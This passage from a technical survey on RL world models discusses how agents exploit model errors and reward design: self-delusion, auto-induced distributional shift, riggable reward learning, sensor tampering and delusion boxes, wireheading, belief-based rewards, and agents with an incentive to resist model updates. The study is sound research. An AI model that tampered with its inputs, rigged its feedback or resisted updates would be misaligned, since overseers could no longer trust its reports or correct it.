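Here p(z | h) is the probability that the dynamics predictor assigns to an imagined latent state, and A is the advantage, the imagined return minus the critic's estimate. H is the entropy of the prediction, and η is the weight on this entropy term, which keeps the predictions from becoming too certain.

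Replacing p(z | h) with the probability of an action turns the formula into the loss that trains an actor. The new loss trains the dynamics predictor to generate a latent state more often if a better-than-expected return followed it, just as an actor learns to do with actions. The original DreamerV3 prevents the actor's loss from changing the world model, while the optimistic version deliberately allows this.

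How far the predictions shift depends partly on how often the robot imagines an event relative to how often it records one. Suppose that a vacuum pass succeeds 70 per cent of the time and that success adds 1 to the advantage. If the robot imagines such passes as often as it records them, the two losses balance at a predicted success rate of 70.002 per cent for α = 0.0001, the value that Mete and colleagues used, and at 72 per cent for α = 0.1. If it imagines them a thousand times as often as it records them, α = 0.0001 also gives 72 per cent. The calculation leaves out the threshold below which DreamerV3 switches off its dynamics loss, which then does not oppose the optimistic loss.

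The optimism may also reach the latent states that the agent infers from real images. If the dynamics predictor predicts a clean floor too often, DreamerV3's representation loss pulls the encoder's output for an ambiguous image towards the vector for a clean floor. The losses for predicting images and rewards counteract this wherever the recordings show a difference.

On a benchmark of 26 Atari games with about two hours of play each, Optimistic DreamerV3 reached a mean score of 152.7 per cent of human performance, compared with 97.5 per cent for the original DreamerV3. Two games, Up N Down and Krull, account for about 54 points of the 55-point gain. In Up N Down, the median score rose from 14,185 to 51,325, which suggests a real improvement. In Krull, the mean doubled but the median fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few exceptional runs produced the gain.

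The case for exploration rests more on games with rare rewards. In Private Eye, the optimistic agent scored nearly twice as much as the original after 40 million samples. In Montezuma's Revenge, it matched the original's score with fewer samples. When Mete and colleagues added the loss to STORM, another world-model agent, the mean rose from 75.9 to 80.7 per cent, and the agent scored in Freeway, where the original STORM never did.

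These scores all come from the real games, so the optimistic loss did more than inflate imagined returns. But too much optimism hurt performance. With α = 0.1, the agent did poorly on a task where it must swing up a pole and is rewarded only near the top. Mete and colleagues also kept α constant, although the theory requires it to shrink, so the model remains biased however much data the agent collects.

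Data can limit the optimism here because the reward comes from the game. If the reward were a function of the agent's latent state, an optimistic encoder could produce high rewards in the real environment too, and the data would confirm the agent's optimism.

### Models that only have to predict value

Researchers can train the model to predict returns accurately instead of training it to produce high returns. For a given set of policies and value estimates, a model is value-equivalent to the real environment if it predicts the same expected reward and the same expected value of the next state, though it may be wrong about everything else. If a vacuum pass leads to a state worth 1 or a state worth 3 with equal probability, a model that always predicts a single state worth 2 is value-equivalent, even if no such state exists.

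MuZero, the game-playing agent whose latent state need not match any observation, learns a model of this kind. Its training compares predicted rewards and values with those from actual play, so an update that inflates a prediction increases the loss. In the optimistic methods, by contrast, a higher predicted value can improve the model's objective even if it is wrong. MuZero's planner can still exploit the model, because it searches for moves with high predicted values and can reach latent states for which training never checked the predictions.

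Value equivalence also holds only for the policies it covers. Suppose the robot learns to finish half-cleaned rooms with the brush, which raises the value of the poorer outcome from 1 to 2.6. A vacuum pass is now worth 2.8 on average. The model still predicts a single state worth 2, because it never represented the two outcomes separately. A model that predicted both outcomes would only need new values for them.

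Training a model to predict value does not fully remove objective mismatch, because the model still learns to reduce an error while the policy learns to raise the return. Eysenbach and colleagues compared MnM-approx with two methods that weight the model's errors by their effect on value. Those two methods performed poorly on the only task used in the comparison, turning a screw with a robotic hand.

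### A world model trained by reward alone

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, removed the prediction loss. At each step, their agent receives the real observation with probability p, and otherwise one that its model generates from the previous observation and action. The agent cannot tell which kind it has received. The model and policy learn together to maximise total reward, and nothing in the training compares the generated observations with real ones.

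The models learned to predict anyway, but only as far as the task required. In one task, the agent had to swing up a pole attached to a cart and balance it. It succeeded when it saw one real observation in ten, and about half the time when it saw one in twenty. Freeman and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the learned models. In one model, the pole came to rest at a slant, which a real pole cannot do. A policy trained there could still swing up the real pole, but balanced it only for a while. When the agent saw real observations more often, it did not need the model, and the model did not learn the dynamics.

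In other tasks too, the gaps in the model depended on what the policy needed. In a grid world where the agent collects apples and avoids fires, a typical model made reliable predictions only for moves down and to the right, which was enough to do well. In a car-racing game, the agent could drive with 70 per cent of the real images missing. Its model predicted upcoming bends, but it sometimes generated a nonexistent turn, an error that lasted until a real image corrected it.

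In the grid world, a different network architecture produced models whose outputs had no recognisable relation to the real observations, yet the policies scored almost as well. The policies had apparently learned to use these outputs as a code. Someone inspecting such a model could not tell from its latent values what it represented or whether it was accurate.

These models were often wrong, but the experiments give no evidence that they learned to inflate the agent's score. Model and policy shared one objective, which included no loss for the model's accuracy. But Freeman and colleagues always calculated the reward from the real state of the environment, so a generated observation could raise the score only by leading the policy to better actions.

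Making the reward depend on the observation that the policy receives would be a small change, but it would remove this protection. A model that supplies nine observations in ten could then show an upright, centred pole every time, and the agent would collect about 90 per cent of the maximum reward while the real pole hung down.

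## How the agent's actions change its beliefs and its training data

A policy can distort its world model even if no reward-seeking update changes the model's parameters. The model takes the agent's actions as input and learns only from the situations those actions lead to. Errors can enter through the action inputs or the training data, and further experience corrects some of them but preserves others.

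### Mistaking an action for evidence

Developers can train one model to predict both what an expert sees and what the expert does, and then have an agent take the actions the model predicts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that such an agent can mistake its own actions for evidence about things it cannot see.

Suppose a box contains a prize half of the time. An expert who knows what is inside opens the box 90 per cent of the time when the prize is there and 10 per cent of the time when it is not. In 1,000 recordings, the expert opens the box about 500 times and finds the prize in about 450 of them. A model trained on these recordings correctly learns that

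P(prize | expert opens) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Now an agent that cannot see inside the box copies the expert. The model predicts that the expert will open the box with probability 0.5, so the agent opens it at random with the same probability. If the agent opens the box, the model treats the action as the expert's and raises the probability of a prize to 0.9. The true probability is still 0.5, because the agent's choice did not depend on what was in the box. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

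The remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions. In the notation of causal inference, do(open) means that the action was set by something other than its usual cause, which here is the expert's knowledge. The Bayesian update then leaves out the probability that the expert would have acted this way, so the belief stays at 0.5.

The agent can still learn from the effects of its actions. For example, it might lift the lid slightly and look for a glint, which appears 80 per cent of the time with a prize and 20 per cent without one. Seeing no glint should lower its belief that there is a prize from 0.5 to 0.2. If the agent has already raised that belief to 0.9 without evidence, seeing no glint lowers it only to 0.69.

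An intervention can also change the hidden variable. When the cleaning robot vacuums, the room is more likely to be clean afterwards, so b should rise. But if the model was trained on data from a cleaner who vacuums only dirty rooms, the robot's own vacuuming should not count as evidence that the room had been dirty. To separate the two inferences, the model must represent whether the hidden variable came before or after the action.

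Self-delusion can get worse with every action. In a simulation by Ortega and colleagues, one of five slot machines pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert plays the best machine in 60 per cent of rounds and each of the others in 10 per cent. If the agent treats its own choices as if the expert had made them, each play multiplies by 6 the odds that the chosen machine, rather than any given other, is the best. A round without a payout divides those odds by 3. Together, the two updates double the odds, so the agent becomes more confident in a machine that has just failed to pay.

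The agent settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of them, it played that machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although the machine paid out only five times. When the agent treated its actions as interventions, it ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs. These runs illustrate the error, but there are too few to show how common it is.

Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to train the correct behaviour. The agent chooses an action, an expert reveals what they would have done in its place, and the loss compares the agent's prediction with the expert's choice. This requires an expert who can respond to the agent's own actions. No number of recordings of experts is enough, because recordings do not show what an expert with the same hidden information would have done after a different action.

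The error disappears if the agent can observe everything the expert knew, and it is small if the agent's observations reveal most of that information. Ordinary reinforcement learning also avoids the error by treating actions as choices made outside the model. But a world model can still make a similar error if the policy that collected its data had information the model lacks.

### How a better policy can produce a worse model

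Some world models, such as MuZero's, predict the reward for a sequence of actions without predicting what the agent will see along the way. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) shows that such a model can predict rewards as if the agent already had information it hasn't yet received.

In their example, an agent that visits a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy bear, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away. An agent that decides in advance to hug whatever it meets earns 0.25 on average. The best policy is to look first and hug only the teddy bear, which earns 0.5 on average.

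The model's prediction for "visit the forest, then hug" depends on the policy that collected the data. If the policy hugged at random, the model correctly predicts 0.25. If the policy hugged 80 per cent of the teddy bears and 20 per cent of the grizzlies, the model predicts 0.70, the average reward of the recorded hugs. If it hugged 95 per cent of the teddies and 5 per cent of the grizzlies, the prediction is about 0.93. The prediction rises as the policy improves because a hug becomes stronger evidence that the bear was a teddy. If staying at home earns 0.6, an agent that plans with either of the higher predictions goes to the forest, where it can earn at most 0.5 on average.

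Rezende and colleagues correct the model by also giving it the policy's intended action, the one the policy chose before random exploration sometimes replaced it. The model learns that the policy will intend to hug in about half of all visits, and it learns what happens when the agent carries out that intention or does something else. In a three-dimensional maze with food placed at random on the left or right, the corrected model generated food at the end of about half of its imagined walks, as it should, while the uncorrected model generated food too often.

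DreamerV3 is less prone to this error because its actor chooses actions based on the same latent state that its world model uses. A model trained on human recordings, like Dreamer 4, could be more prone to it if the players acted on information that the model cannot infer from its input frames.

### How exploited errors correct themselves

An agent that keeps collecting data can correct many of the errors it exploits, because each time it exploits one, it collects more evidence against it. In the wine stain example, vacuuming the real stain produces recordings in which the stain remains, and training on them lowers the prediction for vacuuming until the brush becomes worth trying.

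Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested how much DreamerV3 depends on this loop. They compared three agents on 31 tasks, mostly simulated robots:

- The active agent collected its own data in the usual way.
- The passive agent collected nothing and learned from everything the active agent had recorded.
- The tandem agent learned from the same batches of data as the active agent, in the same order, but began with different random weights.

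The tandem agent is the most informative comparison because it received exactly the same training as the active agent. In many tasks, both the tandem and the passive agents did worse than the active one, which suggests that the recordings were not all that mattered. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The recordings covered the part of the maze around a typical point on its final path 650 times, compared with about 55 times for the passive agent's path and 37 for the tandem agent's.

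Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to model errors that went uncorrected for the offline agents. The active agent's recordings corrected the errors its own policy had exploited, but a policy with different starting weights found other errors. The model's prediction error was also much larger on the offline agents' own test runs. This shows that these agents reached situations the model predicted badly, but not whether the model overestimated the rewards there.

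In a further test, the tandem agent had an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every step of training. This nearly closed the gap in a task with a one-legged hopping robot, but a large gap remained in a task with a four-legged robot. A world model corrected by one policy's experience can therefore be unreliable for another policy.

A small amount of the agent's own experience recovered most of the lost performance. When passive agents collected 10 per cent of their data themselves, they generally matched the active agent. In another version, an agent collected data only when the model's error on the agent's test runs exceeded 1.35 times its error on the recordings. This agent performed about as well while collecting an average of 5.7 per cent of its data itself. However, the test runs also took place in the environment, so this method needs real experience to decide when to collect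 more data.

### Errors that experience does not correct

When all the data are offline, the policy can exploit errors in the world model without producing any evidence against them. For this reason, the survey *World Models* (2026) considers model errors more dangerous in this setting. *Deep SPI* (2025) points out that a model's fit to the recorded data establishes only its average accuracy on that data.

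Recordings of experts make the problem worse because experts rarely get into trouble. Chen and colleagues found that passive agents did worse when trained on only the second half of the active agent's recordings, from when it was more skilled, than when trained on all of them. Zhu and colleagues' video model had the same weakness. In an example from *Rollback* (2026), a model trained on expert recordings shows a block staying upright when it should topple, so the system labels a failed attempt a success.

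Deliberate exploration can also collect data that fills the gaps. Chen and colleagues rewarded an agent for finding situations where its models' predictions differed. The data it recorded helped the offline agents, except on difficult tasks, where much of it was irrelevant. On one of these tasks, in which a four-legged robot learns to run, a mixture of task and exploration rewards worked better than either alone.

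Even with new data, an error persists if the policy never tests it. The robot that underrated the vacuum, for example, kept using the brush and so never corrected its estimate. An overestimate can last too. The agent goes to the forest because the model predicts a reward of nearly 1 for a hug. If it meets a grizzly, it sees the danger and runs, so the hugs in its recordings still end well. The agent earns 0.5 per visit on average, while the prediction for hugging stays near 1. In experiments by Rezende and colleagues, an agent that planned with the uncorrected model consistently preferred the forest to staying at home.

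The loop also needs data from outside the model. Ortega and colleagues consider a language model whose own text becomes part of its later training data. Retraining on that text confirms the model's errors, because the data now contain them.

### Making the data easier to predict

The agent's actions affect which parts of the world it sees, and they can also change the world so that the agent's predictions are more likely to come true. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by learning its users' tastes or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

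Such a shift isn't always bad. A collision warning that makes drivers brake also changes the data, as intended. The researchers therefore distinguish between incentives that are present and those that a learner responds to. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. A present incentive is hidden if the learner would not acquire the behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the scoring method stays the same.

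In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both have an average of zero, so predicting zero for each gives the lowest expected error on the current step. But if the learner's prediction for the first number exceeds 0.5, the second number will be exactly zero on the next step. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an average squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second lowers the total to about 1.25, because the error on the first number rises by about 0.25 while the error on the second disappears.

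Ordinary gradient descent does not find this trick, because each update is based only on the error on the current step, and predicting 0.5 increases that error. The researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. If a learner's predictions on one step happen to be high enough, its problem on the next step is easier, so selection favours it. Learners in large populations often adopted the trick, especially when selection was frequent.

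In the second test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward at each step is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step, but constant cooperation earns more in the long run. The designer wants an agent that considers only the current reward (γ = 0), because such an agent has no reason to change its future data. This agent should defect, and a simple learner did, but population-based training often produced agents that cooperated.

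Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, failed without any selection between learners. With γ = 0 and a little random exploration, it cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. If the previous move were equally likely to be either one, defection would earn 0 on average and cooperation −0.5. But an agent that mostly repeats itself usually defects after defecting, for −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, for 0. The algorithm attributes the effect of the previous move to the current one, a mistake much like the copying agent's with the box.

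Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much they liked what they saw. Population-based training, which selected for accurate predictions of clicks, made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed the user base and users' interests faster. Above 60 per cent accuracy, recommenders trained with selection caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. The simulation shows that the training method can increase these changes, but not that real recommenders cause them, because they were built into the simulation.

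As a countermeasure, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that when a learner manipulated its copy, the next learner there got the benefit. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its normal level in most versions of the two simple tests, but it did not work well in the recommender simulation.

A developer who trains twenty robots and keeps the best one takes the same risk. If the developer selects for accurate predictions, a robot could do well by shutting the cat out of the room.

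### Steering what the agent learns to value

The correcting loop depends on the reward itself staying fixed. Some agents also learn what to value, for example from people's feedback, and may be able to avoid the feedback that would correct them. Everitt and colleagues call improper influence on this feedback "feedback tampering". In their example, an agent is supposed to find out whether its user wants rocks or diamonds, but gets more reward by changing its reward function and avoiding correction.

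Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define when an agent can do this. Let h be the full record of an episode's actions and observations. A learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each possible reward function R. The process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

Σ P(h | π) P(R | h) R, summed over all h and R,

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable, meaning that the agent can push what it learns in a chosen direction. The condition resembles the earlier rule that, under an accurate model, looking at a room cannot raise b on average.

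A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment μ, which the agent can discover but not choose:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all μ.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue. The child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if that is the goal, and 1 for becoming a doctor if that is the goal. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the goal, and the learning process is uninfluenceable. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. The process is riggable, and the child asks the mother because the banker goal offers the larger reward.

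The child would still ask the mother if doing so carried a penalty of 1 whatever the goal, because it would earn 9 by asking her and 1 by asking the father. But asking the father would earn more under either goal, 10 instead of 9 for banking and 1 instead of 0 for medicine. The child gives up that extra reward to influence which goal counts.

An agent can also manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can change its goal so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the colour whose win is rewarded, so the expected reward function does not change. But the agent gains from the change because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

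The researchers tested these cases with Q-learning in a small grid. The agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Until it asks a parent, its reward is the average of the banker's and the doctor's rewards. They treated the mother's answer as the correct goal and compared the agent with one whose reward depended on what the mother would say, whether or not it asked her.

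| What the parents would say | What the agent learned to do | Return by its own reckoning | Return under the correct goal | Return of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | ask the father, who is closer, and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

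In the second case, the agent has learned that asking leads to the less valuable goal, so it stays uninformed. Collecting more data would not help, because the agent controls whether the decisive observation occurs.

The state these agents acted on included their current belief about the goal, so training gave them credit for steering their goals, and they could learn to do it. DreamerV3's actor gets no such credit for changing its reward predictor. If the predictor learned from people's ratings of the agent's behaviour, there would be an incentive to influence those ratings, but it would probably be hidden, in Krueger and colleagues' terms. Keeping the highest-scoring of many trained agents could reveal this incentive.

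Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can become uninfluenceable if the reward depends on what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. But they warn that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. The feedback that lets users repair a faulty reward can therefore also let the agent influence it.

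## Rewards computed from the agent's beliefs

The cleaning robot's designer cares about the floor, and a camera image is only evidence about it. The robot's belief b combines all its evidence, so it is usually a better guide to the floor than any single image. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposed that designers compute an agent's reward from its model of the world instead of from its observations. This weakens the motive for input tampering, because falsifying a sensor need not change what the agent believes. But the reward then depends directly on the agent's latent state, so errors in the model become errors in the reward.

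### Why a false picture need not change a belief

Hibbard explains the idea with an example about his dogs. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from that belief. A film on television gives him false observations, but it does not change his beliefs about the real world because he knows it is fiction. Because he cares about the dogs and not about the sight of them, he has a reason to avoid delusions that would stop him from knowing how they are.

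In the formal version, the agent first finds the most probable model q, given its history h of actions and observations. The model contains hidden states, and z stands for one possible sequence of them. The utility of the history is then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z), summed over all z.

Here u_q is the score the designer assigns to a history together with a sequence of hidden states. The agent does not know which sequence is real, so it averages the score over them. If the cleaning robot scores 1 for a clean room and 0 for a dirty one, this average is b.

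One of Hibbard's examples amounts to a switch that is either on or off. It keeps each setting for four steps, and then a new one is chosen at random. At each step, the agent guesses the next setting and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. The agent's sensor displays the setting, but the agent can also make the sensor display anything it likes, which gives it a simple delusion box.

An honest agent is certain of its guess on three steps in four and has an even chance of being right on the other, so it earns an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875 per step. If the reward compared the guess with the sensor's display, the agent could make the display repeat its guess and earn 1 on every step. Hibbard's reward instead compares the guess with the state of the switch in the agent's model. An agent that overrides its sensor loses track of the switch and can expect only 0.5 per step, so it leaves the sensor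 alone.

This works only if the agent has learned that the switch and the display are separate, so Hibbard gives it a training phase before the reward applies. If the agent overrides the sensor for a step or two and then stops, the display returns to its earlier setting. Something other than the display must have stored that setting, so the simplest model that fits the data has a separate variable for the switch. Similarly, a robot that tapes a photograph over its lens and later removes it will find the dirt still there. If it never removes the photograph, the model can't learn from the robot's recordings to distinguish a clean floor from a hidden one.

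Hibbard gives two examples but does not prove a general result. He also notes that in a world without chance, an agent with an accurate model has no further need to observe, so the reward no longer gives it a reason to protect its sensors.

The form of the reward also affects whether an agent benefits from knowledge. In Hibbard's examples it does, because only correct guesses are rewarded. Suppose the cleaning robot has b = 0.85 and an accurate model, and can either look at the room or keep its lens covered. As before, a look raises b to 0.96 with probability 79.5 per cent and otherwise lowers it to 0.41. The table gives the expected reward at the next step under three rules.

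| Reward | Lens covered | After a look |
|---|---|---|
| b itself | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 if b is at least 0.95 | 0 | 0.795 |
| 1 if b is at least 0.80 | 1 | 0.795 |

With the high threshold, the robot has to look to earn any reward. With the low threshold, it already gets the full reward and looking can only reduce it, so the robot may avoid looking. Its beliefs are accurate in every case, so this is a fault in the reward rule, not manipulation of the latent state. If the reward is b itself, looking helps only by improving the robot's later decisions.

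*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) acknowledges that errors in an agent's model cause errors in a reward computed from it, and adds that model errors can also cause serious failures that are less subtle than wireheading. A robot that drives down the stairs because its model has no stairs fails in this obvious way, but a wrong belief that only raises the reward causes no crash to alert the designer.

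### Input tampering among rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to tamper. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one quantity may directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

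An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. For the robot with the photograph, the path is

action → photograph on the lens → image → reward.

If the reward did not depend on the image, the last arrow would be missing and the robot would have no reason to use the photograph. But an arrow shows only that an influence is possible. A reward program might receive the image and give a reward of 1 whatever it shows. The diagrams can therefore rule out an incentive, provided nobody has forgotten an arrow, but they cannot establish that one exists.

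Another rule is that if every path from a quantity to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence that quantity is to make it more informative. For example, the agent might wipe a dirty lens to see more clearly.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate input tampering in a small grid where an agent must push diamonds, but no rocks, to a goal area. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward function uses the same view to count what is in the goal area. Two special tiles let the agent add a fake diamond or a fake rock to its view. The fakes stay in its view as it moves, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

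An agent that tampers here can no longer find real diamonds, because it sees only fake ones. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could cover that camera and keep its own view clear.

One remedy is to compute the reward from the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based reward that the agent receives only while it follows that policy. In the grid, the agent could receive the reward only if it moves up once, then right once, and then stops. This rules out tampering, but a designer who knows the right moves in advance could program them directly. A useful reward has to indicate success while letting the agent work out how to achieve it.

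Hibbard proposed the other remedy, which Everitt and colleagues call a belief-based reward. The reward function takes the agent's belief state as input, which can be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. In the grid, a model trained to predict observations has to keep track of the real diamonds even when fake ones cover the view, because the agent can clear the view at any time and see what is really there.

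The same argument shows that belief-based rewards fail when a task depends on a fact that no future observation could reveal, because training on observations does not require the model to represent that fact. If dust deep in the carpet never affects any image, b will not reflect it. A history-based reward cannot solve this problem either. Because the belief state summarizes the history, a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based reward can, but the belief state is more convenient to use.

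### When the model changes and the reward rule does not

A belief-based reward converts a list of numbers into a score, and it is correct only if the model encodes its beliefs in the expected way. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90 per cent confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model encodes this belief as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor encodes it as (0.1, 0.9).

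Suppose that state 1 is a clean room, state 2 is a dirty one, and the reward is the belief's first number minus its second. The reward is then 0.8 under the old model and −0.8 under the new one, although the room has not changed. An agent that pursues this reward after the change will make the room dirty. Tampering could produce the new model, but so can ordinary training.

The agent's response depends on whether it accounts for such changes when it plans. Suppose the robot will receive the new model tonight if it returns to its dock. Judged by the old model and the reward rule, tomorrow is worth 8 if the robot cleans and −8 if it spreads dirt. Avoiding the dock wastes battery power, which reduces this value by 1.

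- A robot that considers the change predicts that tomorrow's robot will spread dirt. Docking is worth −8 and staying away is worth 8 − 1 = 7, so it stays away.
- A robot that ignores the change plans as if the old model will choose all its future actions. Docking seems to be worth 8 and staying away 7, so it docks.

Everitt and colleagues make two general claims about agents with belief-based rewards. An agent that considers future changes may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model (Claim 8), while an agent that ignores them has no instrumental goal to influence that model (Claim 9). Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is private, meaning the model and its belief states affect the environment only through the agent's actions.

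The word "may" in Claim 8 reflects the limits of the diagrams. The path runs from today's action through tomorrow's model to tomorrow's action, and from there to the beliefs and rewards as today's model would calculate them. Claim 9 is firmer because it rests on a missing path. The agent uses its current model to predict its future belief states under each possible policy, scores them with the current reward function, and picks the best policy. Its next model appears nowhere in that calculation. (The agent must also assume that its future selves will not treat a change of model as information about the world.)

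Claim 9 does not guarantee good behaviour. The robot that docked did nothing to influence its model, and it will still spread dirt in the morning. The designers have to correct the reward rule whenever they change the model. An agent that considers changes to its model would protect itself from this kind of accident, but it might also resist a useful update.

The reward function must also interpret the belief states correctly. Everitt and colleagues argue that this is possible in principle, because the relationship between the world and the agent's beliefs stays stable if the agent does not tamper with its model.

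### The premises under joint training

In joint training, the model changes after every batch of data, so the relationship between the world and the belief state keeps changing too. Each of Everitt and colleagues' premises is harder to satisfy in this setting, and they left experiments to future work.

A reward function whose code never changes can still reward different things as the encoder changes. A designer could preserve the function's meaning by refitting it after each encoder update, using images of rooms whose condition is known. But the function would then no longer be fixed, and Claim 9 would not cover it without further conditions on how the agent treats changes to its rewards.

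The privacy condition is easier to satisfy. DreamerV3's latent state affects the environment only through the actor's choices, so a robot working alone meets the condition. It fails if people act on the model's contents. Suppose a building manager sees b for every room on a screen and sends human cleaners wherever b is below 0.5. The robot could then gain from a more pessimistic model, because someone else would clean the floor. Even an agent that ignores how its next model will affect its own choices has a reason to influence that model if people respond to it.

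DreamerV3's training resembles planning that ignores future changes to the model, since the model's parameters stay fixed throughout each imagined rollout. This would no longer be true if the agent learned from belief-based rewards recorded before and after a model update. For example, facing the wall might produce data that make the next model overestimate b. If the recorded rewards were left as each model had calculated them, they would rise after the update, and training could credit the robot for having faced the wall. The developer can avoid this by recalculating all the old rewards with the current model. Selecting the highest-scoring of several trained robots would create the same incentive again, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

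The claims also leave out a source of change that matters most in single-objective training. They concern the agent's actions, but the optimiser that updates the model may pursue the reward too. In a diagram, the model's parameters would then be a decision of their own, and the path would be

parameters → belief → reward.

For example, suppose the encoder computes b = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + w)), where x is the evidence from the image and w is an adjustable parameter that starts at 0. For an ambiguous image, x = 0 and b = 0.5. If the reward is b, its gradient with respect to w is b(1 − b), or 0.25 at the start. With a learning rate of 0.1, about 130 updates raise b from 0.5 to 0.9 for the same image. The image-prediction loss may not prevent this, because the decoder can learn to compensate for w. The robot has taken no action to influence its model, so its behaviour is consistent with Claim 9.

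Hibbard assumed a separation between learning the model and maximizing utility, which would prevent these updates. He proved that an agent able to rewrite itself will keep its utility function if the environment can neither read nor alter its program, its discount factor is constant, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges each possible change by its present utility function, and by that standard no other function leads to better actions. But he argued that an agent cannot evaluate a more accurate prediction model by looking ahead with its old one, so it has to learn the model from its recorded interactions. Single-objective training drops this restriction because it changes the model according to the returns the model predicts.

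### Finding the right latent variable

Even in an accurate and stable model, the reward has to use the right variable out of many. Hibbard's agent receives a specification, such as a text, picture or recording, and looks for a matching variable in its learned model. For example, the utility might be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The specification may match several variables, or none, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. If it keeps learning after finding one, the match may change.

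The method can also find a variable that matches the labels well but is the wrong one. Suppose the designer labels pictures of rooms as clean or dirty, and half the rooms are clean. As before, the image shows no mess in 90 per cent of clean rooms and 20 per cent of dirty ones. The model has one variable for whether the floor is clean and another for whether the image shows a mess. Because the designer's labels come from the images, they agree with the image variable every time, but with the floor variable in only 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 85 per cent of cases. A program that picks the best match will choose the image variable, and the robot will again have a reason to tape a photograph over its lens.

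Everitt and Hutter describe the same danger in general terms. They divide the state of the world into an inner part, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion part, the condition of the agent's sensors. If utility depends only on the inner part, the agent gains nothing directly by altering its sensors. But a sensor's reading is also a function of the full state. A utility function that returns this reading is highest when the agent has rigged the sensor, so basing reward on states does not by itself prevent wireheading.

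They consider it hard or even impossible to identify every state with working sensors if the representation is opaque, as a neural network's latent state is. Finding a few states where the sensors certainly work is more feasible, for instance by running the agent where it cannot be deceiving itself. In their toy simulation, two well-chosen states were enough to recover the probabilities of ten candidate utility functions. The robot's designer could similarly inspect some rooms and label them by what is actually on the floor. The floor variable would then match every label, and the image variable would match 85 per cent of them.

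John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that the difficulty is more fundamental, because what people value is itself a function of latent variables in their own models of the world. Someone may want a stranger to be happy, and not just appear happy, even if they will never meet the stranger or find out. But the variable might not correspond to anything. If someone cares about the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, an AI has nothing to optimise. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, a latent variable corresponds to in the world or in another model.

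In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The pictures mostly come from the news, and people give a world a low rank if they notice mass graves in them. The AI concludes that people want killings kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead does not solve the problem, because they may not be able to predict the consequences. Someone from before modern science, for example, would lack the concepts to judge a plan that involved genetic engineering.

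An AI that adopts the human model inherits its mistakes, while one that uses a better model may have no variable that matches what people meant. But Wentworth thinks some concepts will carry over. Trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one gives information about others, so even an alien would have reason to recognise the pattern. Dirt may be similar. Whether a room is tidy depends more on its owner, and a robot's model could predict images very well without a variable for tidiness.

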